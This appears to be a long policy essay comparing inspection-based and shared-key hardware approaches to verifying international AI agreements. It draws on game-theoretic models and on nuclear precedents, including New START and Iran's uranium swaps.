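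The dead zone contains only five cases, and the article follows one of them closely, so the pattern is only suggestive. It does bear on where to store warheads. If the building were far from any military base, inspectors would have little else to see there. But they would still have to search the bases for hidden stocks, where the trade-off is worst. As a compromise, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed for a bomb.

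### Inspections that answer one question

In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles that would let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. American officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. As a treaty came closer, they realised that it would also let Soviet inspectors into stealth aircraft plants. However, inspectors can sometimes check a weapon without seeing it.

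The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which the Soviet Union made in the same factory. The first stages of the two missiles were identical, but the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister. It showed whether a missile was banned without revealing the rest of its design. Coe and Vaynman give this sensor part of the credit for the treaty.

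Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to hide. When they discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe in August 1986, General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find weak and disorganised divisions and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. No sensor could have changed their minds, although a safer method of inspection must have made it easier to act on their new view.

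Checking warheads is harder. A state could deposit dummies and keep the originals, so an inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also carries information about the design. Physicists have therefore worked on instruments that compare the container with a known warhead and display only whether the two match. The host has to trust that the instrument isn't recording anything else, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it. Even a perfect instrument can't detect warheads that the host doesn't present for inspection.

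Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral agency could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied. But they point out that the state may think the agency is biased or that a rival's spies have infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to fear such infiltration.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes comparable methods that states could use to check that nobody is training a very large AI model. One method would limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but send little to other groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and chips but not the code. Another method would attach a secure processor to each chip to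 check its work without passing on the details.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods to need years of research. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, and Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But a state with secrets in its data centres would be most reluctant to grant that access.

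Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe, who place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of AI systems to tell military from civilian ones. Scher and Thiergart avoid this by checking how much computing a state does, whatever the purpose. That could work for a limit on the size of training runs, but it would not reveal what an army did with a smaller model. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments strongly want an agreement.

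### Rivals who want an advantage

Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, doubts that governments want an arms control agreement. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to overturn it. Their weapons serve that aim, so they have no reason to accept limits that would make the present order more stable. More openness about weapons would not change this, and talks might only make the parties' differences clearer. Trachtenberg quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain but does not need one.

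Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. Their model requires the two sides to share only one goal, which is to avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. A treaty could even leave one side with more weapons than the other, if that was how the race would have ended anyway.

This reply works only if both sides think there is something to save. In the example, war is worth 5 to A. If A expected to do better in war and valued it at 6, the surplus would fall from 2 to 1, and the chance of detection needed to deter B would rise from 31% to 86%. If each side expected to win the race cheaply, or counted every saving by its rival as its own loss, there might be no surplus, and then no inspection system could help. Trachtenberg's claim about Russia and China implies that the surplus is close to zero.

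Trachtenberg supports his argument with the history of treaties that disappointed the United States. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its force of large missiles after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, so a limit on defences didn't persuade Moscow to stop building offensive weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Russia later violated the INF Treaty, but it did so years after the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule, so the violation is weak evidence of what inspectors could have prevented. Both cases fit Trachtenberg's view that treaties do not end a rivalry, but neither shows that the rivals had nothing to gain from a treaty.

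Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes a milder argument, based partly on Schelling, that inspection methods matter only once both sides are willing to bargain. Leaders may see little harm in having no treaty, because no recent crisis has been as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A government that seems eager for a deal may also have to make concessions on other issues to get it. Russian officials, for example, could hold back on arms control to gain leverage in talks on Ukraine. Unlike Trachtenberg, Weisiger thinks governments could become more willing to bargain, most obviously after a nuclear crisis, but finds it unclear whether the false alarms of the Cold War made them much more open to arms control.

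### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin suspended his country's participation and said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

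Both governments had accepted these inspections for years, so at least one level of monitoring had been informative enough and safe enough for both. The inspection methods were no more revealing in 2023, but the United States was helping Ukraine fight Russia, so Russia could reasonably have thought that anything American inspectors learned had become more dangerous. In the model, a rise in O can end a deal that used to work. Putin may also have been using the inspections to put pressure on Washington, as Weisiger's argument would suggest, and the public record fits either motive.

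The disputes since then have mostly been about other issues. According to a Reuters report carried by Fakti.bg (2026), Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, particularly by building up its missile defences. President Trump called the idea good but never took it up. He wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, but China refused. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day.

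On 19 November the presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three already had such a dialogue with Britain and France, and that it had produced no tangible results since 2010. Negotiations on new limits had still not begun. The association campaigns for disarmament and Trachtenberg opposes relying on it, but they agree that the present obstacle is political.

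### What would settle the question

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman uses both politics and inspection to explain arms control agreements. A state that is almost certain its rival would cheat won't negotiate. If upheaval in the rival's politics makes the state less certain, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with strict monitoring. When the INF Treaty was close in 1987, American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere, and Soviet advisers had been studying how far the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan. Friendly states that become less sure of each other may also sign agreements as a precaution, with light monitoring. Vaynman does not try to settle whether arms control is worth having, which Trachtenberg disputes.

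We can't tell from the INF Treaty which of these explanations is right, because the sensor arrived at about the same time as the political change. Researchers would learn more from cases in which only the technology or only the politics changed. They would also have to include negotiations that never started, and judge how dangerous the inspections would have been before looking at whether the states agreed. Records of private discussions would help show whether a government that complained of spying believed its own complaint. Such records exist for Saddam's Iraq and, in part, for Gorbachev's Soviet Union, but not for Putin's decision in 2023.

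Governments could also test this more directly by offering a state that objects to spying inspections that reveal only whether it has complied. If it still refuses, spying was probably not its main concern. Limits that governments can verify by satellite alone would provide an even better test, because they require no inspectors. The United States and Russia could agree now to cap their missile silos, as they did in 1972. If they did so but then deadlocked over mobile missiles and stored warheads, that would support Coe and Vaynman. So far they have agreed on neither, which favours Trachtenberg and Weisiger, although ten months without a treaty is a short time to judge by.

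## Would shared keys over AI chips hold better than inspection?

Inspection can show that a state has broken an agreement, but other states still have to respond. Some engineers want AI chips to enforce agreements themselves. The chips would accept new rules only when several governments had signed them, so no government could lift a limit alone. The Thor missiles in Britain used a similar arrangement, in which an American officer held the key to a lock. Each chip would have its own lock, and the key would be a digital signature.

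### Rules that no government can change alone

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor all data going in and out. The second processor could certify facts about the chip's work, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model's design. It could also block work that breaks a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could hold the power to change those rules. Petrie and colleagues doubt the great powers could find a neutral third party they all trusted, and think this system could take its place.

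Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of agreement that could use such chips. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report, so that each government can prove to the others that it is keeping the limits. If one stops, the others retaliate, probably by dropping the limits too. Under a shared-key agreement, the chips enforce the limits and accept a change only if all the member governments, or a large fraction of them, have signed it.

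Shared keys are attractive because they could bind a state that later becomes stronger. Powell argued that such a state can't credibly promise to leave others a share of what it will be able to take. If it needed its rivals' signatures to change the rules on its own chips, its promise would be easier to believe. The members also wouldn't have to agree on who hosts a common store, because the chips could stay in their owners' data centres.

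A state could still make new chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this but expect it to happen gradually, which would give the other states time to react. They note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. For now, then, a state would find it harder to replace locked chips than a nuclear power would to replace stored warheads.

States would also have to agree on what the rules should guarantee. A state behind in AI would want them to guarantee the balance of power, by requiring the leader to share its technology or hold back from developing it. The leader would much rather promise only not to build weapons that threaten others, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie argue that by the time someone invents a threatening technology the treaty didn't foresee, the weaker state may be too far behind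 to demand new terms. It therefore has reason to insist on the broader guarantee early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

Rivals would have to trust the lock itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if rivals couldn't agree on a single design, each bloc could supply one of two processors, and the device would shut down if their outputs didn't match. Schelling describes a similar arrangement, in which two partners each put a padlock on a vault. Security might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%, which Aarne and Petrie think states could tolerate.

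Nobody has built a shared-key system for AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware on a four-point scale of readiness. Physical inspection of data centres gets the highest rating, because inspectors could start now. Joint cryptographic approval of training runs gets the lowest, "speculative". It has no prototype, and designers haven't settled what should happen if a signer fails to respond. Chips that count their own computations are simpler, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them were in use.

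### When it pays to leave first

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when either kind of agreement would hold. Two blocs have agreed to limit AI, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one of them defects, the other eventually notices and the race resumes. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability P(doom). Otherwise one side wins, which is worth U(W) to it, and the other gets nothing. The first defector wins with probability P(W|D). Neither side gains by defecting as long as

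U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, defecting is worth 1.35 times the first defector's chance of winning, so the agreement holds if that chance is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the chance must be below 0.56.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
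| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Where the limit is below 0.5, defecting is worthwhile even if it brings no head start. However, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes defecting unattractive even to a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the risk only has to exceed one third, rather than two thirds, to deter such a state.

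The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie's figure of 1.5 is a judgement, chosen as a compromise. A state that cared only about how much it controlled would value winning at 2 to 10 times its share under the agreement, while a state content with what it has would value it at little more than that share. Fearon's basic model assumes that states are risk-neutral, which here means a value of at least 2 for two equal blocs. At a value of 2, a head start that raised the defector's chance of winning from 50% to 56% would be enough to break the agreement.

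The 10% risk is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, who gave a median probability of at least 5% to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure because the survey didn't ask specifically about an uncontrolled race. But the model depends on the risk that governments perceive, which may differ from researchers' estimates.

People who want their country to race often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing greatly increases the dangers to the winner as well, that the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else, and that a state's own choices affect whether its rival races. The two camps disagree about whether the quantity in Aarne and Petrie's inequality is above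 1, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, or below 1, which makes it a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does.

The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.08 from the race, so it would refuse an agreement worth only 1. Its rival can expect just 0.27. Together they would get 1.35 from racing and 2 from the agreement, so the rival could offer the leader better terms and still gain, provided it has something the leader values.

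### Why the honest side stays bound

Aarne and Petrie think that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than shared keys. Any member can walk out of it, but once the honest side sees a breach, it can put its own chips to work immediately, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50%. Under shared keys, if one side escapes the locks, the other is still bound by them. It can't lawfully remove them without the defector's signature, and removing them any other way may take a long time.

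Suppose that each month of head start adds three percentage points to the defector's chance of winning. Under a verification agreement, the honest side takes two months to notice the breach and one to respond, so the defector's chance is 59% and defecting is worth about 0.80. Under shared keys, the honest side takes the same two months to notice but another seven to free its chips or obtain others. This raises the defector's chance to 77% and the value of defecting to 1.04, slightly more than keeping the agreement.

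This comparison assumes that the escape succeeds. A government can leave a verification agreement whenever it likes, but an attempt to escape the locks might fail. If a failed attempt always came to light and led to an even race, worth 0.675, a state in this example would gain by trying only if its chance of success was above about 89%. But if failed attempts went unnoticed, a state would lose almost nothing by failing and could keep trying. Shared keys therefore still depend on inspectors, who would have to look for attempts to break the locks as well as for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would need to track and inspect at least some of the chips under either agreement.

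Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which shared keys would be safer than inspection. If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, the others would have no time to respond to a warning, and only a lock on the chips would help. They don't find this plausible at present.

Verification also leaves members with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the agreement could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. In the model, that danger makes the agreement more stable, because it gives each side more reason not to defect. Schelling's hostages deter defection in the same way, and they also make the outcome worse if the agreement fails anyway.

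### When one signer refuses

Rules for AI would need frequent updates, because the technology changes quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules could expire after, say, three months, and that a chip without current rules would stop working. This would prevent a state from keeping old, looser rules on some of its chips. But if every government has to sign each update, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

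That gives each signer a way to demand concessions. Whoever can best endure a shutdown has the advantage, as in Fearon's standoffs over terms. A country whose economy depends heavily on AI would want to settle quickly, while one that uses little AI could wait. The leader in AI, whose signature matters most, would therefore have the most to fear from giving others a key. A state that had secretly evaded the locks could endure a shutdown best, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

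The obvious remedy is to let some of the signers extend the old rules while talks continue. How well it works depends on how many signatures an extension needs.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| All | One government can stop every chip |
| A majority | With three signers, any two can threaten the third |
| One | A government can agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some chips on the old ones |

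If states changed the rules by majority vote, no single state could block a change, but a majority could pass a rule that slowed only the chips or models that one country used. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, that country would need four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect the major powers to insist on enough votes to protect themselves, which would bring back the veto. The Soviet Union also worried about being outvoted under Baruch's plan.

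A veto also lets any signer block a new restriction, so the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant government will accept. The governments could instead start with strict rules and allow only changes that loosen them, so that a veto would leave the strict rules in place. This would suit governments that had just been through a serious accident, but they couldn't add a restriction if they discovered a new danger.

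A shutdown would do less harm if chips with expired rules could still do ordinary work in small groups. Governments would then have less to lose from a deadlock and less reason to give in to threats. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions. They also mention an argument for the veto, that AI development affects everyone and should stop unless all the major powers consent.

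### What losing is worth

In the model, losing the race is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy it. Changing the assumption makes defection more tempting, because a defector that loses still has something left. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the chance of winning above which defection is the better choice falls from 0.74 to 0.69 when losing is worth 0.25, and to 0.61 when losing is worth 0.5.

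A greater risk of catastrophe also weakens the threat to resume the race, a threat the model takes for granted. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and losing 0.5, that a race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that the honest side would have a 40% chance of winning it. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.45. If giving way would mean losing without a catastrophe, which is worth 0.5, the honest side would rather give way. A rival that knew this could defect without expecting any response. So a greater risk of catastrophe can undermine the agreement, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's version it always helps.

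### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how long states would have to respond to a breach, and how that time would change during a pause. His example is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. In his model, a follower is six months behind a leader and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

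During a mutual pause, both sides stop making their models more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their available computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work two years into the pause would therefore have far more computing power than one that resumed on the first day, and would catch up in 5.74 months. The visible gap between the two countries would be the same as before.

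Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret advance and whether both sides would pay for it. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side, an open race is worth 1 to each, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the side that makes it. If cheating is caught in time, an open race follows. Cheating therefore gains nothing on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month and the response window is w months, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383.

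Monitoring reduces each side's payoff by 27 × m. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by the unrounded limit on m shows that the window has to be at least 6.89 months. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each side of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
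|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last through month 31.8. It wouldn't necessarily fail then, but the game would no longer apply, because the leader would resume work at the end of Gan's planned 36-month pause before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two sides couldn't start cooperating.

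These dates come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements. Gan chose the values that governments place on each outcome, and he says that no evidence guides the most important ones. The model also treats the follower passing the paused leader as decisive, although in the same scenario the leader would still finish first after resuming work. The direction of change holds more generally, since compute that keeps growing leaves less time to respond.

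A 32% chance of catching a cheat may also be too low for most governments, because about two in three breakouts would succeed. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with the most sensitive nuclear material. Reaching 90% within 12 months would cost each side about 5.2 in Gan's units, more than three times what it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the danger that inspectors will learn something that helps an attacker, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If states feared that danger as much as they minded the expense, the total cost would double, and in Gan's example they would never begin. Chips that certified compliance without revealing anything else could greatly reduce the danger, even if nobody shared the keys.

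Gan's model also helps compare the two kinds of agreement, although he doesn't use it that way. He finds that the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the honest side needs a month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. A side that had to free its chips from shared locks could easily need longer. The members could agree in advance to release everyone's chips after a confirmed breach, but they would have to decide who confirms it, and a false alarm would restart the race.

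Greater danger doesn't always help in Gan's model either. His main example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but his wider scenario assumes 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume work in response to a breakout, so its threat to resume isn't credible. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work. Cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

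### How fast compute is growing

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Actual growth is somewhat slower. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, which means it doubled in about seven and a half months. In October 2026 the group estimated that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

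Slower growth would give an agreement more time. Gan finds that cooperation between two equal rivals could last until month 12.4 if a breakout becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress. With a nine-month doubling time, the same formula gives about month 17. Growth could also change during a pause. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, or governments might stockpile chips in case the pause ended.

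Whether an agreement can start also depends on how far apart the rivals are. In Gan's model, if the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start at Gan's original monitoring cost. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's model, if a follower that far behind learned nothing from the leader, an agreement could start at the original monitoring cost only if the follower had less than about half the leader's compute.

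Growing compute shortens the window, so states could try to control the chips as well as how they use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Inspectors would watch the chips in person at first, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant devices to take over more of the monitoring.

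The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tracks the production of new chips so that none go missing, but tracking doesn't stop the total from growing. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking only if the members also froze their research capacity. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but such research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

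### Leaving openly

An agreement also needs terms for ending it. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early. The START treaty of 1991 allowed withdrawal with six months' notice, and New START shortened this to three. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

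Finke recommends that a limit on the computing used to train AI last five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

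Finke based the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members who saw a non-member start building would be free to respond by the time it finished. He assumes that members can't halt each other's chips. With shared keys they could, so a notice period would mean little unless the other members had to release a departing state's chips. But a state that could count on that release would no longer be firmly bound.

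Notice protects the others only against a state that leaves openly, since a state running a secret programme gives none. Five years is also a long time in Gan's model, where the response window for the two equal rivals would by then be about half a month. The comparison is rough, because Finke's limit would let AI keep improving through better methods and data, while Gan's pause stops progress altogether. But it suggests the members should review their monitoring much more often than every five years.

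### When a closing window invites an attack

A state that expects to lose its chance to respond may act first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of an AI race. If governments believe the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the rest, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets there, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its advantage. Powell's condition for preventive war is that a rival's future gains exceed what war would destroy, and this would be easy to meet if the gain was domination.

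If both governments could see that Gan's window would close in month 19, when monitoring would stop being worthwhile, each might prefer to break out or strike the other's data centres in month 18. Expecting that, they might act even earlier. Gan doesn't model this, because his game covers one review date at a time and assumes a future breakdown has no effect on today's choices.

But the shrinking window differs somewhat from the shift in power that Fearon described, in which one side rises and the other declines. During a pause, both sides add compute, so both become more able to break out. Between equal rivals, this is better understood as a growing first-strike advantage. It becomes a motive for preventive war when one side's window closes faster, as in Gan's main example, where the leader has less and less time to respond to the follower.

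Nuclear weapons would make such a war extremely destructive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could count on complete domination. Both give states less reason to attack. Shared keys could reduce the incentive further if the weaker state believed they would last, because it would keep a say over its rival's AI. If it thought the locks might fail without warning, it could be more afraid than under inspection, because it could still be restricted when its rival no longer was.

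### How close an agreement is

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues report, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Finke says efforts to reach an international agreement were still at a very early stage in 2026. At the World Economic Forum that year, the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Governments would also have to decide what to limit. Finke suggests that they could restrict what AI systems can do instead of how much computing goes into them, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without human help. But nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that would hold up against developers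 trying to get around the limit, so inspectors can't yet check a capability limit and engineers can't build one into a chip.

### Tests that could separate the two designs

Researchers could measure some of the quantities in these models. Two governments could let a team run a forbidden training job inside a group of cooperating data centres and time how long the other side's inspectors took to find it. Repeated trials would show whether a verification agreement could keep the first defector's chance of winning near 50%. Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification would look sound if inspectors usually needed a few weeks, but much weaker if they needed a year.

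Someone first has to build a prototype of the shared-key system that experts from rival countries can test. The tests should record how often the locks hold, how often failed attempts to break them are detected, and how long an honest signer would take to get its own chips working again after a breach. Governments could also try the system in one small data centre and let the rules expire while one signer refused to cooperate. That would show whether the fallback rules worked, though the signers would have far less at stake than in a real dispute.

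Neither kind of test can reveal how much a government values winning or how badly it fears losing, the two numbers that affect the result most. Officials have reason to misstate them in negotiations, so their choices would be better evidence. Neither the United States nor China has offered to put even a few of its most advanced data centres under a lock that the other could refuse to open. A country that did so would show that it feared a race more than dependence on its rival.

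## What happened when nuclear material was placed in other hands

Governments have sometimes let others hold nuclear material. Iran has negotiated since 2009 over who should hold its uranium, and once shipped most of it to Russia. Ukraine gave up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and the United States keeps nuclear bombs on the bases of its NATO allies. These arrangements differ in who held the material, who could take it back, and what the depositor received in return and when.

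### Iran's fuel swap

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons generally need about 90%. In 2009 Iran had about 1,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Its research reactor in Tehran, which made medical isotopes, would soon run out of its 20%-enriched fuel.

In *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, Crail describes the swap that France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA proposed that October. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of uranium to Russia in one batch by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to about 20%, and France would make it into fuel. Iran agreed in principle but then said it needed "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive, since it would have neither the uranium nor the fuel while it waited.

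Iran suggested exchanging the uranium for the fuel simultaneously on its own soil, or in small batches. A simultaneous exchange would have left the uranium in Iran until the fuel was ready. Small batches protect both sides when the stock is fixed, but Iran's was growing. By French estimates, the stock reached 2,000 to 2,400 kilograms by May 2010, which means Iran added roughly 57 to 114 kilograms a month. If Iran had shipped out 120 kilograms a month, it would have replaced between about half and nearly all of each batch before the next one left.

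Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the IAEA, proposed putting the uranium in escrow in Turkey. President Obama endorsed the idea in a letter to Brazil's president in April 2010, and Iran accepted it on 17 May. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), usually known as the Tehran Declaration, gives the terms. Once the four parties to the original offer had committed themselves, Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms in Turkey within a month and receive 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could send observers.

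Under the 2010 Tehran Declaration, Turkey would return Iran's uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request if anyone broke the terms. The declaration didn't name anyone to judge whether the terms had been broken, so in practice Iran could have decided for itself. The Algerian escrow of 1981 left less room for interpretation, because it depended on whether 52 American hostages had left Iran.

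The declaration settled who would hand over material first, but by then Iran's uranium was a less valuable concession. According to Crail, 1,200 kilograms was about enough for one weapon if Iran enriched it further. The swap would have left Iran with 400 kilograms in October, a third of that amount, but with 800 to 1,200 kilograms by May, possibly enough for a weapon. Iran had also started enriching uranium to 20% itself in February, and on the day of the declaration its nuclear chief said this would continue.

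Hillary Clinton, the American Secretary of State, said the declaration was "buying time for Iran" (quoted in Real Instituto Elcano, 2010). American officials said Iran had signed only to avoid new sanctions. Brazil's foreign minister replied that nobody had told him Iran's enrichment to 20% would ruin the deal, but the Americans disputed his account. The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and no uranium went to Turkey.

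Iran might have signed the declaration in May either to get the fuel or to delay sanctions. Accepting the declaration would have helped to show which, because Iran would have had to ship its uranium long before the fuel was due. But the United States would have had to hold up a resolution it had spent weeks negotiating, and Iran might have used the extra time to enrich more uranium.

### The shipment of 2015

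The nuclear deal of July 2015 allowed Iran to keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. On 28 December a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of Iran's low-enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it promised. This time Iran handed over the material first, and sanctions relief began only 19 days later.

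Iran gave up ownership of the uranium, so the 2015 nuclear deal needed no conditions for returning it. Iran's insurance against the deal failing was the roughly 5,000 centrifuges it was allowed to keep running. It needed them after May 2018, when President Trump left the deal and restored the sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021.

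Both sides carried out the exchange on time, but the part of the deal that had to continue for years failed. Iran gave up the uranium in a single shipment, while sanctions relief had value only as long as each new American president continued it.

### Where to put 440 kilograms

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons by the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the ceasefire of 8 April did not settle the conflict.

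Russia offered to take Iran's enriched uranium. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Can Take Iran’s Enriched Uranium. Will That Happen?* (2026), the nuclear specialist Dmitry Gorchakov says that Russia could transport and store it, and that Iran trusts Russia more than the United States. But a custodian has to be acceptable to both sides, and American officials ruled Russia out. Trump wanted to bring the uranium to the United States, where Iran could hardly expect to get it back.

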